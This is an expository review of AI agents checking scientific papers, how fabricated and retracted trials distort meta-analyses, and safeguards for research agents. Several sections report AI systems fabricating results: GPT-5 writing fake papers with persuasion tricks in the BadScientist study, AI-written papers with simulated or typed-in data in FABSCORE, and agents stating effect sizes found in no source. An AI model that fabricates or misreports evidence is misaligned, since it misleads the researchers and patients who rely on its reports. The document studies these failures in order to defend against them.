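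Mathematicians have had good results using AI to check published papers. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, checked a few dozen in his own areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a 2023 paper of his own, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found a flaw in a proof in a section he had long been unsure about. Mathematics is a favourable case because an expert can usually tell whether a proof is wrong by reading it, whereas reading a paper about a clinical trial can't settle whether the trial took place.

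### Rerunning the analysis

If a study's data are available, an agent can go beyond the printed numbers and repeat the analysis. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, describe a prototype that does this for social science papers:

1. The model reads the paper and writes a specification of the table it has to reproduce, including the variables, the sample and the treatment of missing values.
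2. It matches the paper's variables to columns in the data file.
3. It writes analysis code, and a program runs it.
4. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again.
5. If the code works, the model scores the match with the published table from 0 to 100.
6. Below a score of 95, it lists the differences and revises the code, keeping the best attempt so far.

The loop is a sensible way to catch coding mistakes, but a model that keeps adjusting its choices until the numbers match may arrive at an analysis that the original authors never described. The match would then hide a problem, such as an undisclosed exclusion, that a single attempt without adjustments would have exposed. Kubota and colleagues demonstrated the prototype on one sociology paper from 1996, so they can't say how often this happens.

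A larger test avoided the problem by telling the models to calculate their own results instead of reusing the published statistics. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave models the claims and data from 180 published studies and had them analyse each study five times. They compared effect sizes using Cohen's *d*. Their main model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a usable estimate for 169 studies.

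| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same conclusion | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 50% | 58% | 55% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 24% | 34% | 31% |

The comparison with human analysts suggests that the bottom row does not mean most of the studies are wrong or the models are bad at statistics. For 82 of the studies, researchers had already reanalysed the data as part of a project that took several years. Their estimates came within 0.05 of the original in 28% of cases, compared with 40% for Opus 4.7, and they reached the original conclusion in 83% of cases, compared with 95% for the model.

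That doesn't make the model the better analyst, because the human researchers were free to choose their own methods, while the model was given the paper and may have followed the authors' choices more closely. Its estimates correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with those of the human analysts (0.11). The comparison does show that competent people often get a different number from the same data, so an agent's failure to reproduce an effect size is only weak evidence against the paper.

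When Holtdirk and colleagues removed the methods section, the share of close matches stayed at 24%, and when they supplied only the abstract, it was still 22%. The model may have been making standard choices whatever the paper said. If so, a mismatch would often reflect these standard choices rather than a mistake in the paper.

Agents have reported much lower success rates in machine learning. According to the Chinese news report *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an American company used agents in July 2026 to audit all 168 papers chosen for talks at ICML, a leading conference. Of these papers, 92 made at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 of those 92 papers, and more than 80% in only 8.

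Many of the failures had mundane causes, such as missing files or outdated software, and four papers depended on AI models that were no longer available. Others are harder to excuse. One paper, for example, claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released trained 6.31%. Checking the paper's text alone would have found nothing wrong with the 0.77% figure.

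### False alarms

Different models can give very different answers to the same question. After his test of retraction knowledge, Thelwall asked the same three offline models whether each journal article in his benchmark set contained "clear errors" in its methods. He told them not to mention anything they were unsure about. Gemma 3 27B reported clear errors in 97% or more of the papers in every journal. GPT OSS 120B reported them in 58% to 95% of papers, depending on the journal. For DeepSeek R1, the range was 58% to 86% of the papers for which it gave a usable answer.

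Thelwall checked some of these reported errors by hand. Some reports were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Among 30 articles, he found two reports that seemed plausible, but both were too complicated for him to confirm. In the humanities journal, Gemma reported errors in 97% of the papers and GPT OSS in 58%, so the result depended more on the model than on the research.

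Thelwall used open models that were well behind the best ones when he published his results in April 2026, with a simple prompt and no second pass to remove false positives. Bianchi and colleagues also found mistakes in nearly every paper, and most of those mistakes were real. But Thelwall asked about flaws in research methods, which leave more room for opinion than a formula or a sum.

A public dispute in November 2026 shows that this problem persists with stronger models. Casey Handmer, an entrepreneur with a background in physics, announced that he had used Claude Opus 5.5 to find 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. He wrote that the project had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000, and that most of the errors were "still uncorrected" even though other researchers had cited the papers many times.

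*In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of the 872 errors were the AI's and not the astronomers'. Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, also objected to how Handmer described the scale of the work. The 50,000 papers got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that screening found very little. The 872 errors came from a close reading of 659 papers, an average of about 1.3 per paper.

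Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at some of the claims about papers he knew. The first claim on the list concerns a 2015 paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes as they grow. Claude objected that the simulations matched the observations only because the authors had mixed different calibrations of the measurements. Torrey thought the authors' wording was perhaps generous but that they had evidence for it. He added that Claude's proposed correction relied on a single calibration that specialists generally avoid.

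Torrey co-authored one of the papers that criticise the 2015 result, so he had no obvious motive to defend it. His reading is persuasive for that claim, but he examined only a few of the 872, and he picked papers he already knew. We therefore can't tell from the exchange what share of the list is wrong. Handmer's basic point could hold even if much of the list is wrong, because a few hundred real errors in highly cited papers would still be worth correcting.

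The case does show how an agent can turn a scientific disagreement into an "error". Whether two calibrations can be combined is a question for specialists, and their answer may change. An arithmetic error isn't open to revision in this way. It would be safer for an agent to report the two kinds of finding separately, although it would first have to tell them apart.

### Why finding errors doesn't mean finding fraud

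SPOT, CRED and the GPT-5 checker all measure how well a model finds mistakes. SPOT even excludes much of the evidence for fraud. It includes only errors that authors admitted, and forgers seldom admit to forgery. Son and colleagues also removed any error that a reader could find only with outside material, such as the same image appearing in two papers.

*BadScientist* tested deception directly. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, had GPT-5 write papers on AI research without running any experiments. It made up the results and used five tricks to make them convincing:

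- claiming dramatic improvements over earlier methods;
- comparing the new method only with weak rivals;
- adding precise-looking statistics and promises of code to come;
- polishing the terminology and layout;
- hiding a gap in a mathematical proof.

Three other models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers. Jiang and colleagues set the score needed for acceptance by running the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to a 2025 conference. With the most successful approach, the reviewers accepted 82% of the fabricated papers.

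The reviewers often raised integrity concerns in their comments but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance. A human reviewer would be unlikely to recommend a paper while suspecting that its data were invented. A model that gives separate scores for clarity, significance and so on may treat the suspicion as one weakness to weigh against several strengths.

Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies. They asked the reviewers to look for signs of fabrication while reviewing, and in another version to look only for those signs, without reviewing the paper. Neither helped much, and the reviewers' accuracy at telling fabricated papers from real ones was barely better than chance.

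All the models in that experiment date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better at some of it. A model that can find 99% of planted errors in CRED has a good chance of spotting a gap in a proof. But better models would also help fraudsters write fake papers. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites a more recent experiment by Baumann and colleagues on reviews for a 2026 conference, in which authors could get better AI-generated reviews by having AI rewrite their papers.

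The deeper difficulty is that a good fabrication can be internally consistent. Every check on a published paper compares things that ought to agree, such as a mean with its sample size or a table with the text. If a forger uses a program to invent the patients and ordinary software to analyse their data, the numbers will all agree because they come from one data set, and the paper's only false claim will be that the patients exist.

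Bayes' rule makes the point precisely. After a check, the odds that a paper is fabricated are

odds after = odds before × P(result | fabricated) / P(result | genuine)

If 3% of papers are fabricated, the odds that a given paper is fabricated are 3 to 97. A warning sign that is ten times as common in fabricated papers as in genuine ones raises those odds to 30 to 97, a probability of about 24%. But if the forger's program imitates real data well, every check result is about equally likely for a fabricated paper and a genuine one. The probability then stays at about 3%, no matter how many checks the agent runs or how intelligent it is.

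Better checkers could also help forgers, who can run them before submitting. Honest authors already do this. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger writes that many colleagues now put their drafts through an AI model before posting them. He reports that a search for counterexamples in 793 mathematics preprints found a major error in 5.95% of those from before August 2026, but in only 1.46% of those from August and September. The second figure represents just two papers, but the share with no counterexample also rose, from 36% to 61%, as one would expect if authors were fixing errors first. If a paper mill did the same, its papers would look cleaner than those of an honest author who skipped the check.

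An agent can check more when it has the raw data, and a program could run Carlisle's searches for copied rows in seconds. But Kubota and colleagues point out that in most cases of fabrication the forgers deliberately keep the raw data unavailable, and the team's own replication system works only with public data. If a forger does share an invented spreadsheet, the published results will reproduce perfectly, so an agent that treated successful reproduction as a sign of honesty would trust the fraudulent paper more.

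Evidence missing from a paper is sometimes in the records of the work. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a December 2026 study that found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers by AI agents, and notes the limits of checking only the final manuscript. An investigator can in principle ask for every file and log an AI agent produced, while few hospitals could supply such complete records for a trial from ten years ago.

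### Using the checks to judge quality

Even a check that works can mislead an agent that reads too much into the result. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example whether its references exist and its code produces its results. Epistemic filtering uses machine-detectable signals to judge how good the science is. She accepts integrity filtering but argues that research on AI reviewers keeps moving into epistemic filtering. The signals she found proposed in 23 recent papers included statistical significance, preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and whether a result survives changes to the analysis.

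She objects that none of these signals reliably separates good science from bad. A real effect may fail to replicate because the follow-up studies are too small, and a false one can replicate every time if each study repeats the same measurement error, much as a badly calibrated scale gives everyone the same wrong weight. Preregistration suits studies that test a definite prediction, but an agent that demanded it would mark down exploratory work, where researchers can't know in advance what they will find.

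An agent can also easily repeat an analysis in thousands of slightly different ways, but if 90% of the versions agree, that does not mean the result is 90% likely to be true. As Hullman explains, somebody chose which versions to include, so they are not a random sample, and a flaw in the data will affect all of them.

She also expects authors to adapt by producing more of whatever a reviewing system rewards and putting less effort into things it can't measure, such as better theory. She doesn't think leaving the final decision to a person solves the problem either. People tend to rely too heavily on a system's warnings, especially when short of time, and a reviewer can't weigh a warning properly if the system's designers never worked out what it means.

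Hullman proposes that developers state what a signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it should influence and when it will fail. She shows why these details matter in a worked example using psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was significant, or whether it replicated, helped to judge how strong the effect was relative to the noise, but not whether the effect was in the right direction.

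GRIM and statcheck mostly fall on the safe side of her line. If a mean is impossible, something in the report is wrong, however interesting the study. Problems arise when an agent combines such failures into a score for the whole paper, because they are common in ordinary research too. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a set of Stanford slides, similarly proposes letting machines gather evidence for reviewers but leaving significance, novelty and the decision to publish to experts.

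Hullman wrote about peer review, where an editor can ask an expert to settle a doubtful case, but a research agent often has nobody to ask. When it pools ten trials into one estimate, it has to decide how much weight to give each one. Keeping a flagged trial at full weight is as much a judgement about its quality as removing it.

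## How does a literature containing fraud distort an agent's conclusions?

A meta-analysis usually weights each trial by its precision, and a forger can make an invented trial look as precise as they like. How much the invented trial distorts the agent's conclusion then depends on how much genuine evidence the agent also finds.

### One fabricated trial in a meta-analysis

Suppose an agent finds three genuine trials that tested whether a drug prevents deaths. Each reports a risk ratio, which is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug. Meta-analyses pool the logarithms of these ratios, so a ratio of 1 becomes 0. The agent also finds a fabricated trial reporting a 59% reduction in deaths.

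| Trial | Log risk ratio (*y*) | Standard error (*SE*) | Weight (*w* = 1/*SE*²) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest A | −0.05 | 0.15 | 44.4 |
| Honest B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 30.9 |
| Honest C | −0.08 | 0.20 | 25.0 |
| Fabricated | −0.90 | 0.20 | 25.0 |

A fixed-effect meta-analysis assumes that all the trials estimate the same true effect. Its pooled result is the weighted average

Σ(*w* × *y*) / Σ*w*, with a standard error of 1/√Σ*w*

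The honest trials average −3.60/100.3, or −0.036, which is a risk ratio of 0.96 with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.79 to 1.17. Adding the fabricated trial changes the average to −26.1/125.3, or −0.208, and the risk ratio to 0.81 (0.68–0.97). Although the fabricated trial has only 20% of the weight, it makes a drug with little or no effect seem to prevent about a fifth of deaths, and it makes the result statistically significant.

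A random-effects meta-analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials. It estimates how much the effects vary, adds that variance (τ², here about 0.13) to each trial's *SE*², and recalculates the weights. The result is 0.78 (0.53–1.17). The interval includes no effect, which is a useful protection, but the estimate has moved further from the honest estimate because adding the same variance to every trial makes the weights more equal, raising the fake trial's share of the weight to 24%.

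Another warning sign for the agent would be the high *I*², the share of the variation between trials that chance doesn't explain, which is 80% here. These protections weaken when several fabricated trials agree with each other.

| Trials pooled | Fixed effect | Random effects | *I*² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Three honest trials | 0.96 (0.79–1.17) | 0.96 (0.79–1.17) | 0% |
| Plus one fake claiming 59% fewer deaths | 0.81 (0.68–0.97) | 0.78 (0.53–1.17) | 80% |
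| Plus three such fakes | 0.67 (0.57–0.77) | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) | 84% |
| Plus three fakes claiming 30% fewer deaths | 0.84 (0.73–0.98) | 0.84 (0.73–0.98) | 0% |

With three extreme fakes, *I*² stays high but even the random-effects result becomes significant. The last row is more worrying because an agent that relied on *I*² to find suspicious trials would miss the fakes. Each fake has a standard error of 0.20 and reports a believable 30% reduction. None is significant by itself and *I*² is zero, yet the pooled result is significant.

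### Retracted trials in published reviews

The best evidence on real meta-analyses comes from the VITALITY study. Xu, Fan and colleagues (*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, 2025) searched the citations of 1,330 retracted randomised trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They were able to reproduce 3,902 of the meta-analyses in these reviews, and recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

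| Change after removing retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---:|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

Removing the retracted trials changed neither the direction nor the significance of the result in about four fifths of the analyses. Small analyses were more vulnerable. The odds that the direction changed were 2.6 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more. In 5% of the affected analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so removing them left no evidence.

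Some of these changes would probably have happened even if the retracted trials had been sound. Removing any trial widens the confidence interval, which can make a significant result non-significant. The study has no comparison in which sound trials are removed. The direction changed in 8.5% of analyses whose retracted trials had data problems and in 8.0% of those whose trials had been retracted for other reasons. Either the stated reasons are a poor guide to whether the data were reliable, or some of the changes come from having fewer trials.

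Other changes are too large to dismiss. One of the reviews, Carlisle's on drugs for nausea after surgery, included Fujii's trials. It pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron and found nausea more common with droperidol (risk ratio 1.36, 1.05–1.77). When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, only three remained and the ratio fell to 0.94 (0.67–1.33). All eight trials in another comparison, of dizziness with droperidol and with a placebo, were also removed. A 2014 guideline that drew on this review called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established", citing "valid meta-analyses".

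The team found 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from 68 seriously distorted reviews. Some of their recommendations may still be right, because a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result.

In 38% of the 847 reviews, at least one of the trials had already been retracted before the review was published, so checking for retractions could have caught the problem. The other reviews became unreliable after publication, when journals retracted trials they had included. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction.

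People wrote all of these reviews, so VITALITY can't show how often AI agents include retracted trials. But an agent that quotes the reviews repeats their errors, and if it runs its own meta-analysis, retracted trials can distort the result in the same way.

### Ivermectin

The antiparasitic drug ivermectin became a popular treatment for Covid-19 partly because of one trial. Ahmed Elgazzar and colleagues in Egypt released it as a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. According to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, it was among the largest ivermectin trials of its time, it reported over 90% fewer deaths, and many reviews included it. The preprint server withdrew the paper in July 2021 over evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the data.

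The news broke shortly after Andrew Hill and colleagues had published a favourable meta-analysis that included the trial. The editor of the journal that published the meta-analysis says on a blog hosted by NEJM (2022) that Hill immediately offered to retract it and analyse what had gone wrong. The replacement, *Ivermectin for COVID-19* (2022), reports a risk ratio for death of 0.08 (0.02–0.35) in the potentially fraudulent trial and 0.96 (0.56–1.66) in the trials with a low risk of bias. The latter figure is similar to that of the honest trials in the worked example.

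Other reviewers were slower or less open. Cruciani explained in *Correction* that his team had submitted a review in August 2021 without knowing that the server had withdrawn the trial in July. Pierre Kory's team, which wrote another influential review, reran its analysis without the trial and reported that the results hardly changed. But the team had also added three new studies and dropped an old one without saying so, which makes it hard to tell what effect removing the trial had.

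The ivermectin literature also shows that a pooled result can depend on weak trials even when heterogeneity is low. *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, a later meta-analysis of ten trials with 3,472 patients, found that the odds of death were about half as high with ivermectin (odds ratio 0.51, 0.30–0.88). *I*² was 29%, which the reviewers called low. The odds ratio was 0.35 in the trials with a high risk of bias and 0.89, with no significant benefit, in those with a low risk. *I*² was zero in both groups. A high risk of bias is not evidence of fraud, but the weaker trials evidently gave consistent results, showing a benefit that the better trials didn't find.

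Looking for outliers would not have helped with prevention either. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* lists four trials. In the one by Elgazzar, which is suspected of fraud, 2% of people on ivermectin and 10% of the controls became infected, a ratio of 0.20. Two other trials, both at high risk of bias, reported even larger effects, with ratios of about 0.16 and 0.13. The outlier was the most reliable of the four, a Singapore study in which infections were about as common with ivermectin (14.6%) as with vitamin C (13.7%). An agent that discarded outliers would have removed that study and kept Elgazzar's.

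Risk-of-bias ratings did separate the ivermectin trials fairly well, but, as the submissions to *Anaesthesia* showed, an agent can't count on that.

### The disease that didn't exist

An AI system can also repeat a fake that a careful human reader would recognise at once. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team created the best-known example, an invented eye condition called bixonimania. Computer screens supposedly caused it, and its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts the experiment.

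Osmanovic Thunström noticed while teaching that few students understood where language models get their information. She wanted a clear case in which a chatbot's answer could be traced to its source. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about the condition.

The preprints were openly absurd. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The papers credited funding to the Galactic Triad and *The Lord of the Rings*, and thanked Professor Ross Geller, a character in the sitcom *Friends*, and colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one paper stated that it was made up.

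By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers came after users asked about bixonimania by name. Others came after general questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, which is more troubling because those users had not mentioned the disease.

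Researchers cited the preprints too, presumably without reading them. The medical journal *Cureus* published one of the citing papers and retracted it in 2026. The preprint server has also removed both fakes.

The chatbots may have found the fake papers by searching the web, since the papers were only a few months old and training data are often older than that. A search for an invented word returns only documents that use it, so the chatbots would have found no honest research to contradict the papers. Many of the jokes were in places such as the acknowledgements, which an abstract or a search snippet leaves out. An agent that read the full text would have had a better chance of noticing them.

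The experiment had no control condition and tested only chatbots from 2024, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate. But it shows that a fabricated paper can get from a preprint server into medical advice within months, and into a journal as well. Most fraudulent papers are harder to spot than this one because their authors try to hide the fraud.

### How agents select and weigh studies

Agents already attempt whole meta-analyses, and *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that runs from the search to the pooled estimate. Two benchmarks from June 2026 measure how well agents do parts of this work. Neither includes planted fraudulent papers, so they measure general weaknesses that fraud could exploit rather than the effect of fraud.

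In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the questions from 86 published meta-analyses and a collection of 140,585 article records. The best search tool's top 200 results contained 91.7% of the studies that experts had included in the meta-analyses, but the systems' final reports listed at most 51.2% of them. Two research agents that search repeatedly, GPT-Researcher and Open Deep Research, listed 30.3% and 27.2%. Both ran on GPT-5.4 and named about five studies per report.

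Better searching wouldn't solve this. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only the studies that the experts had included, it still listed just 48% of them. The systems also classified the overall conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and their answers matched the experts' in 51% to 62% of cases.

An agent that leaves out half of the evidence at random is less likely to include a fraudulent trial, but any it does include will distort the result more. Suppose 20 equally precise trials exist, 19 with no effect and one fake with a log risk ratio of −0.90. Pooling all of them gives a risk ratio of 0.96. An agent that picks five at random will miss the fake three times in four, but when it includes the fake, the risk ratio is 0.84. On the log scale, the average error is the same as when pooling all 20, but the worst-case error is four times as large. Real selection isn't random. If agents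 prefer studies with clear and striking results, which MetaSyn did not test, they will pick fakes more often than chance would predict.

The other benchmark, SciConBench, looks at the written conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned Cochrane reviews into questions and let agents search the web while software blocked access to the review itself. They then split each conclusion into single facts. Factual precision is mainly the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and factual recall is the share of the review's facts that the agent covers. The F1 score combines them:

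F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In Princeton University's *SciConBench* (2026), the best system at launch, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337. New models join the test every month. In the September 2026 round, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and six other models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The two rounds used different sets of reviews, so the comparison is approximate. The Cochrane authors' own conclusions score 0.95 on the same scale, so strict marking alone does not explain the low scores.

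In the launch tests, between 45% and 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. This is less serious than it sounds, because a longer conclusion has more chances to include an error. GPT-5.1 without search tools stated about 47 facts per conclusion, and the review contradicted only 3.9% of them. If those errors were spread at random, about 85% of its conclusions would contain at least one.

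Consumer tools could open the Cochrane review, yet 56% of conclusions from Google's AI Overview and 51% of those from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, contained a contradiction. These figures are the closest either benchmark comes to measuring how often AI tools ignore contrary evidence, but they are imperfect because the tools may not have opened the review.

Most of the failures happened after the agents had found their sources. Jung and colleagues examined 20 logs and found synthesis mistakes in 18. Some agents overstated evidence that was "very uncertain", and some reported effect sizes that were not in any of the documents they had retrieved. Overstating certainty would make fraud more harmful. Cruciani's ivermectin review, for example, included the withdrawn trial but rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. An agent that repeated the estimate without the rating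 would leave out the reader's only warning.

Both benchmarks treat the human review as the correct answer. This is reasonable for most questions, but human reviews can include fabricated trials. About 17% of the contaminated meta-analyses in VITALITY came from Cochrane reviews. An agent that correctly left out a fabricated trial could lose marks for disagreeing with the reviewers.

### Missing null results

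A fake also has more influence when honest studies that found no effect go unpublished. If honest trials B and C in the worked example had not been published, the agent would pool trial A with the fake and get a risk ratio of 0.70 (0.55–0.89), compared with 0.81 when all the honest trials are available. B and C could be missing without any dishonesty, because journals and authors both tend to prefer positive results.

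Chauhan tries to put numbers on this problem in *Dead Science Walking*. The "null result gap" is the difference between how successful published hypotheses look and how many are true:

Δ = P(presented as positive | published) − P(true | published)

Chauhan assumes that psychology papers report success for 92% of their hypotheses. A large project replicated about 36% of 100 studies, so the gap between the reported success rate and the replication rate is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. These estimates are rough, partly because they are based on the assumption that every failed replication proves a finding false.

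In the model, an AI system is then assumed to widen the gap in three steps. Retrieval favours positive papers by a factor of 1.4, the language model makes them sound more positive by a factor of 1.3, and an automated evaluator favours confident claims by a factor of 1.2. The product of these factors is an "amplification index" of 2.18.

Chauhan chose these multipliers with related research in mind, such as a study in which language models' summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases. Nobody measured the multipliers in a working system. Chauhan argues that smaller values lead to the same conclusion, since even 1.1 at every step gives 1.33. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can never be below 1. The model assumes that AI systems don't reduce the bias, so it can't be evidence that they amplify it.

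The paper also calculates the index in two ways. The formal definition multiplies only the three factors (1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2), which gives 2.18. A later calculation also multiplies by the gap (0.56), which gives 1.22. Both versions have the same name, so anyone who quotes the index has to say which one they mean.

A one-sided literature could plausibly mislead an agent, although the numbers supporting this are weak. Chauhan gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily exhausts it. Early studies supported this, but a large 2016 replication across many laboratories found little effect. An agent that retrieved only the early studies could propose new treatments based on ego depletion and cite real papers for every claim. Fraud would make such a literature even more one-sided, because people who invent results have little reason to make them disappointing.

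### When agents write the papers

AI systems now write papers, which other agents may later retrieve as evidence. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, checked 144 AI-written papers against the papers' own code. A coding agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracted 6,978 claims, mostly numerical results. It compared each claim with the code and any saved results, and reran the experiments where necessary.

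It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not settle 28.8% and classified 21.2% as fabricated. The rates varied greatly between sources. In the table, Agents4Science is a 2025 conference for papers whose main author is an AI system, and the other sources are automated research systems.

| Source | Year | Papers checked | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Scientist | 2024 | 30 | 43.3% |
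| MLR-Agent | 2025 | 30 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2025 | 27 | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 2025 | 27 | 81.5% |
| FARS | 2026 | 30 | 10.0% |

Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" in a broader sense than in research misconduct, to mean any mismatch between a paper and its code or results, including wrong formulas and programming bugs. Fabrication in the narrower sense was still common. In about 590 of the 1,479 fabricated claims, the system had used artificial data in place of real data, simulated part of an experiment, or typed in its values. Those cases make up roughly 8% of all the claims.

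The flags seem reliable, since human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 they reviewed. The experts did not search for fabrications that the program had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

The newest system, FARS, did much better than the rest, with fabrications in only 0.4% of its claims. This is encouraging, but FARS is only one system, and its developers have not disclosed which models it uses. Papers written by older systems will also stay online after those systems are replaced.

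An agent that reads only the text of a paper with fabricated claims will probably miss them. AI reviewers at Agents4Science raised concerns about 13.8% of the fabricated claims that a code check found. Most of the reviews that caught a fabricated claim relied on contradictions within the paper, and very few compared the paper with its code.

A feedback loop could form if one agent writes a paper with an invented result, a second agent cites it, and a third counts both papers as support. Chauhan calls it "replication laundering" when a repeated claim comes to look like independent confirmation, and acknowledges that the evidence for it is indirect. Chen and colleagues measured how often AI-written papers contain false results, but not how often other agents retrieve and believe them.

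The loop could do considerable damage even if agents never invented anything. If two agents reanalysed the fabricated trial in the worked example and published the results without making clear that they had reused its data, a later agent could count the same invented patients three times. The fixed-effect risk ratio would then fall from 0.81 to 0.67, just as it would if forgers had produced three separate trials.

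## What protections can be built into a research agent?

Developers can have a research agent run seven checks before it relies on a paper, starting with quick look-ups and leaving the steps that need judgement for later. Existing software carries out some of these checks, but nobody appears to have tested all seven together.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
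| 1. Match each paper to its DOI | Invented or mixed-up references | Papers without a DOI | One free query per paper | Working tools, no known accuracy test |
| 2. Look up its status, then repeat before the report goes out | Recorded retractions and expressions of concern | Bad papers without a notice | One free query per paper each time | Indirect: Consensus cited fewer retracted papers after improving its data |
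| 3. Check uploaded files the same way | Retractions newer than the file | Files the agent can't identify | One free query per file | Popular tools failed a small test in 2025 |
| 4. Check each paper's own sources | Claims built on retracted work | Long chains of citations | Many look-ups, plus reading | Used on published reviews |
| 5. Run numerical tests | Impossible statistics | Careful fabrications | Little computing, much judgement | Poor at separating fraud from sound work |
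| 6. Recompute without doubtful studies | Conclusions that depend on them | Fakes that nobody suspects | Low, if the agent has the numbers | Researchers have done it for published reviews |
| 7. Show what the agent excluded and why | The agent's own mistakes | Mistakes in lists nobody reads | A few lines of text | Proposed, with no known test |

### Identifying a paper and looking up its status

Most automatic look-ups use a paper's DOI, so an agent first has to identify the paper. Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2* describes an open-source program that answers questions from a folder of papers. A language model infers each paper's title and DOI, and the program then queries services such as Crossref. Because the model can guess wrong, users can instead supply a list giving each file's correct DOI.

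If a reference is matched to the wrong record, a retracted paper can appear sound, or a sound paper can appear retracted. To catch such mistakes, the add-on described in *New Scholar Sidekick plugin for Zotero 7-9* compares a reference's title and authors with those registered for its DOI. It reports a mismatch when a real DOI appears with an invented title, a common error in AI-written references.

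Once the agent has the right DOI, the look-up is simple. Crossref's *Retraction Watch* explains that Crossref's free query service covers both publishers' own notices and the Retraction Watch database, which curators update every working day. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.retraction_tool* shows how an agent can use this service:

1. Reject anything that isn't a valid DOI.
2. Request the paper's record from Crossref.
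3. Confirm that the record has the DOI the agent asked for.
4. Collect the notices attached to the record and remove duplicates.
5. Report retractions, expressions of concern and corrections separately.

If Crossref has no record of the DOI or doesn't respond, the tool returns an error. An agent has to treat this as "status unknown", because reading it as "not retracted" would clear papers it couldn't check. The tool also has no rule for reinstated papers, so it could report one as retracted if the old notice is still in the record.

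The data behind the look-up also have gaps. Crossref warns that its Retraction Watch data are less complete for expressions of concern than for retractions, and some entries have no DOI. The University of Pittsburgh's health sciences library notes that some retractions take weeks to reach the Retraction Watch database. Zotero missed the paper discussed in the forum thread *Retracted articles*, although Crossref had marked it as retracted about four months earlier. Querying Crossref's combined records would have caught that retraction, and searching PubMed would catch some of the other missed retractions.

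The agent should repeat the look-up on the finished reference list, because the model may have added references from memory or worked from an old index. PaperQA2, for example, saves the index it builds for a folder and reuses it for later questions. The free *retraction* package for the R programming language can do the final check. It scans a manuscript or bibliography for retracted papers and reports a confidence level for each match.

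### What PaperQA, Zotero and scite do with a retraction

PaperQA2 checks for retractions when it fetches a paper's details, but it's unclear from the documentation whether it then drops a retracted paper or warns the user. Its filter for unwanted documents is off by default. The program can also add a citation count and a phrase such as "domain leading peer-reviewed journal" to a paper's reference, but neither is a good sign of the paper's integrity.

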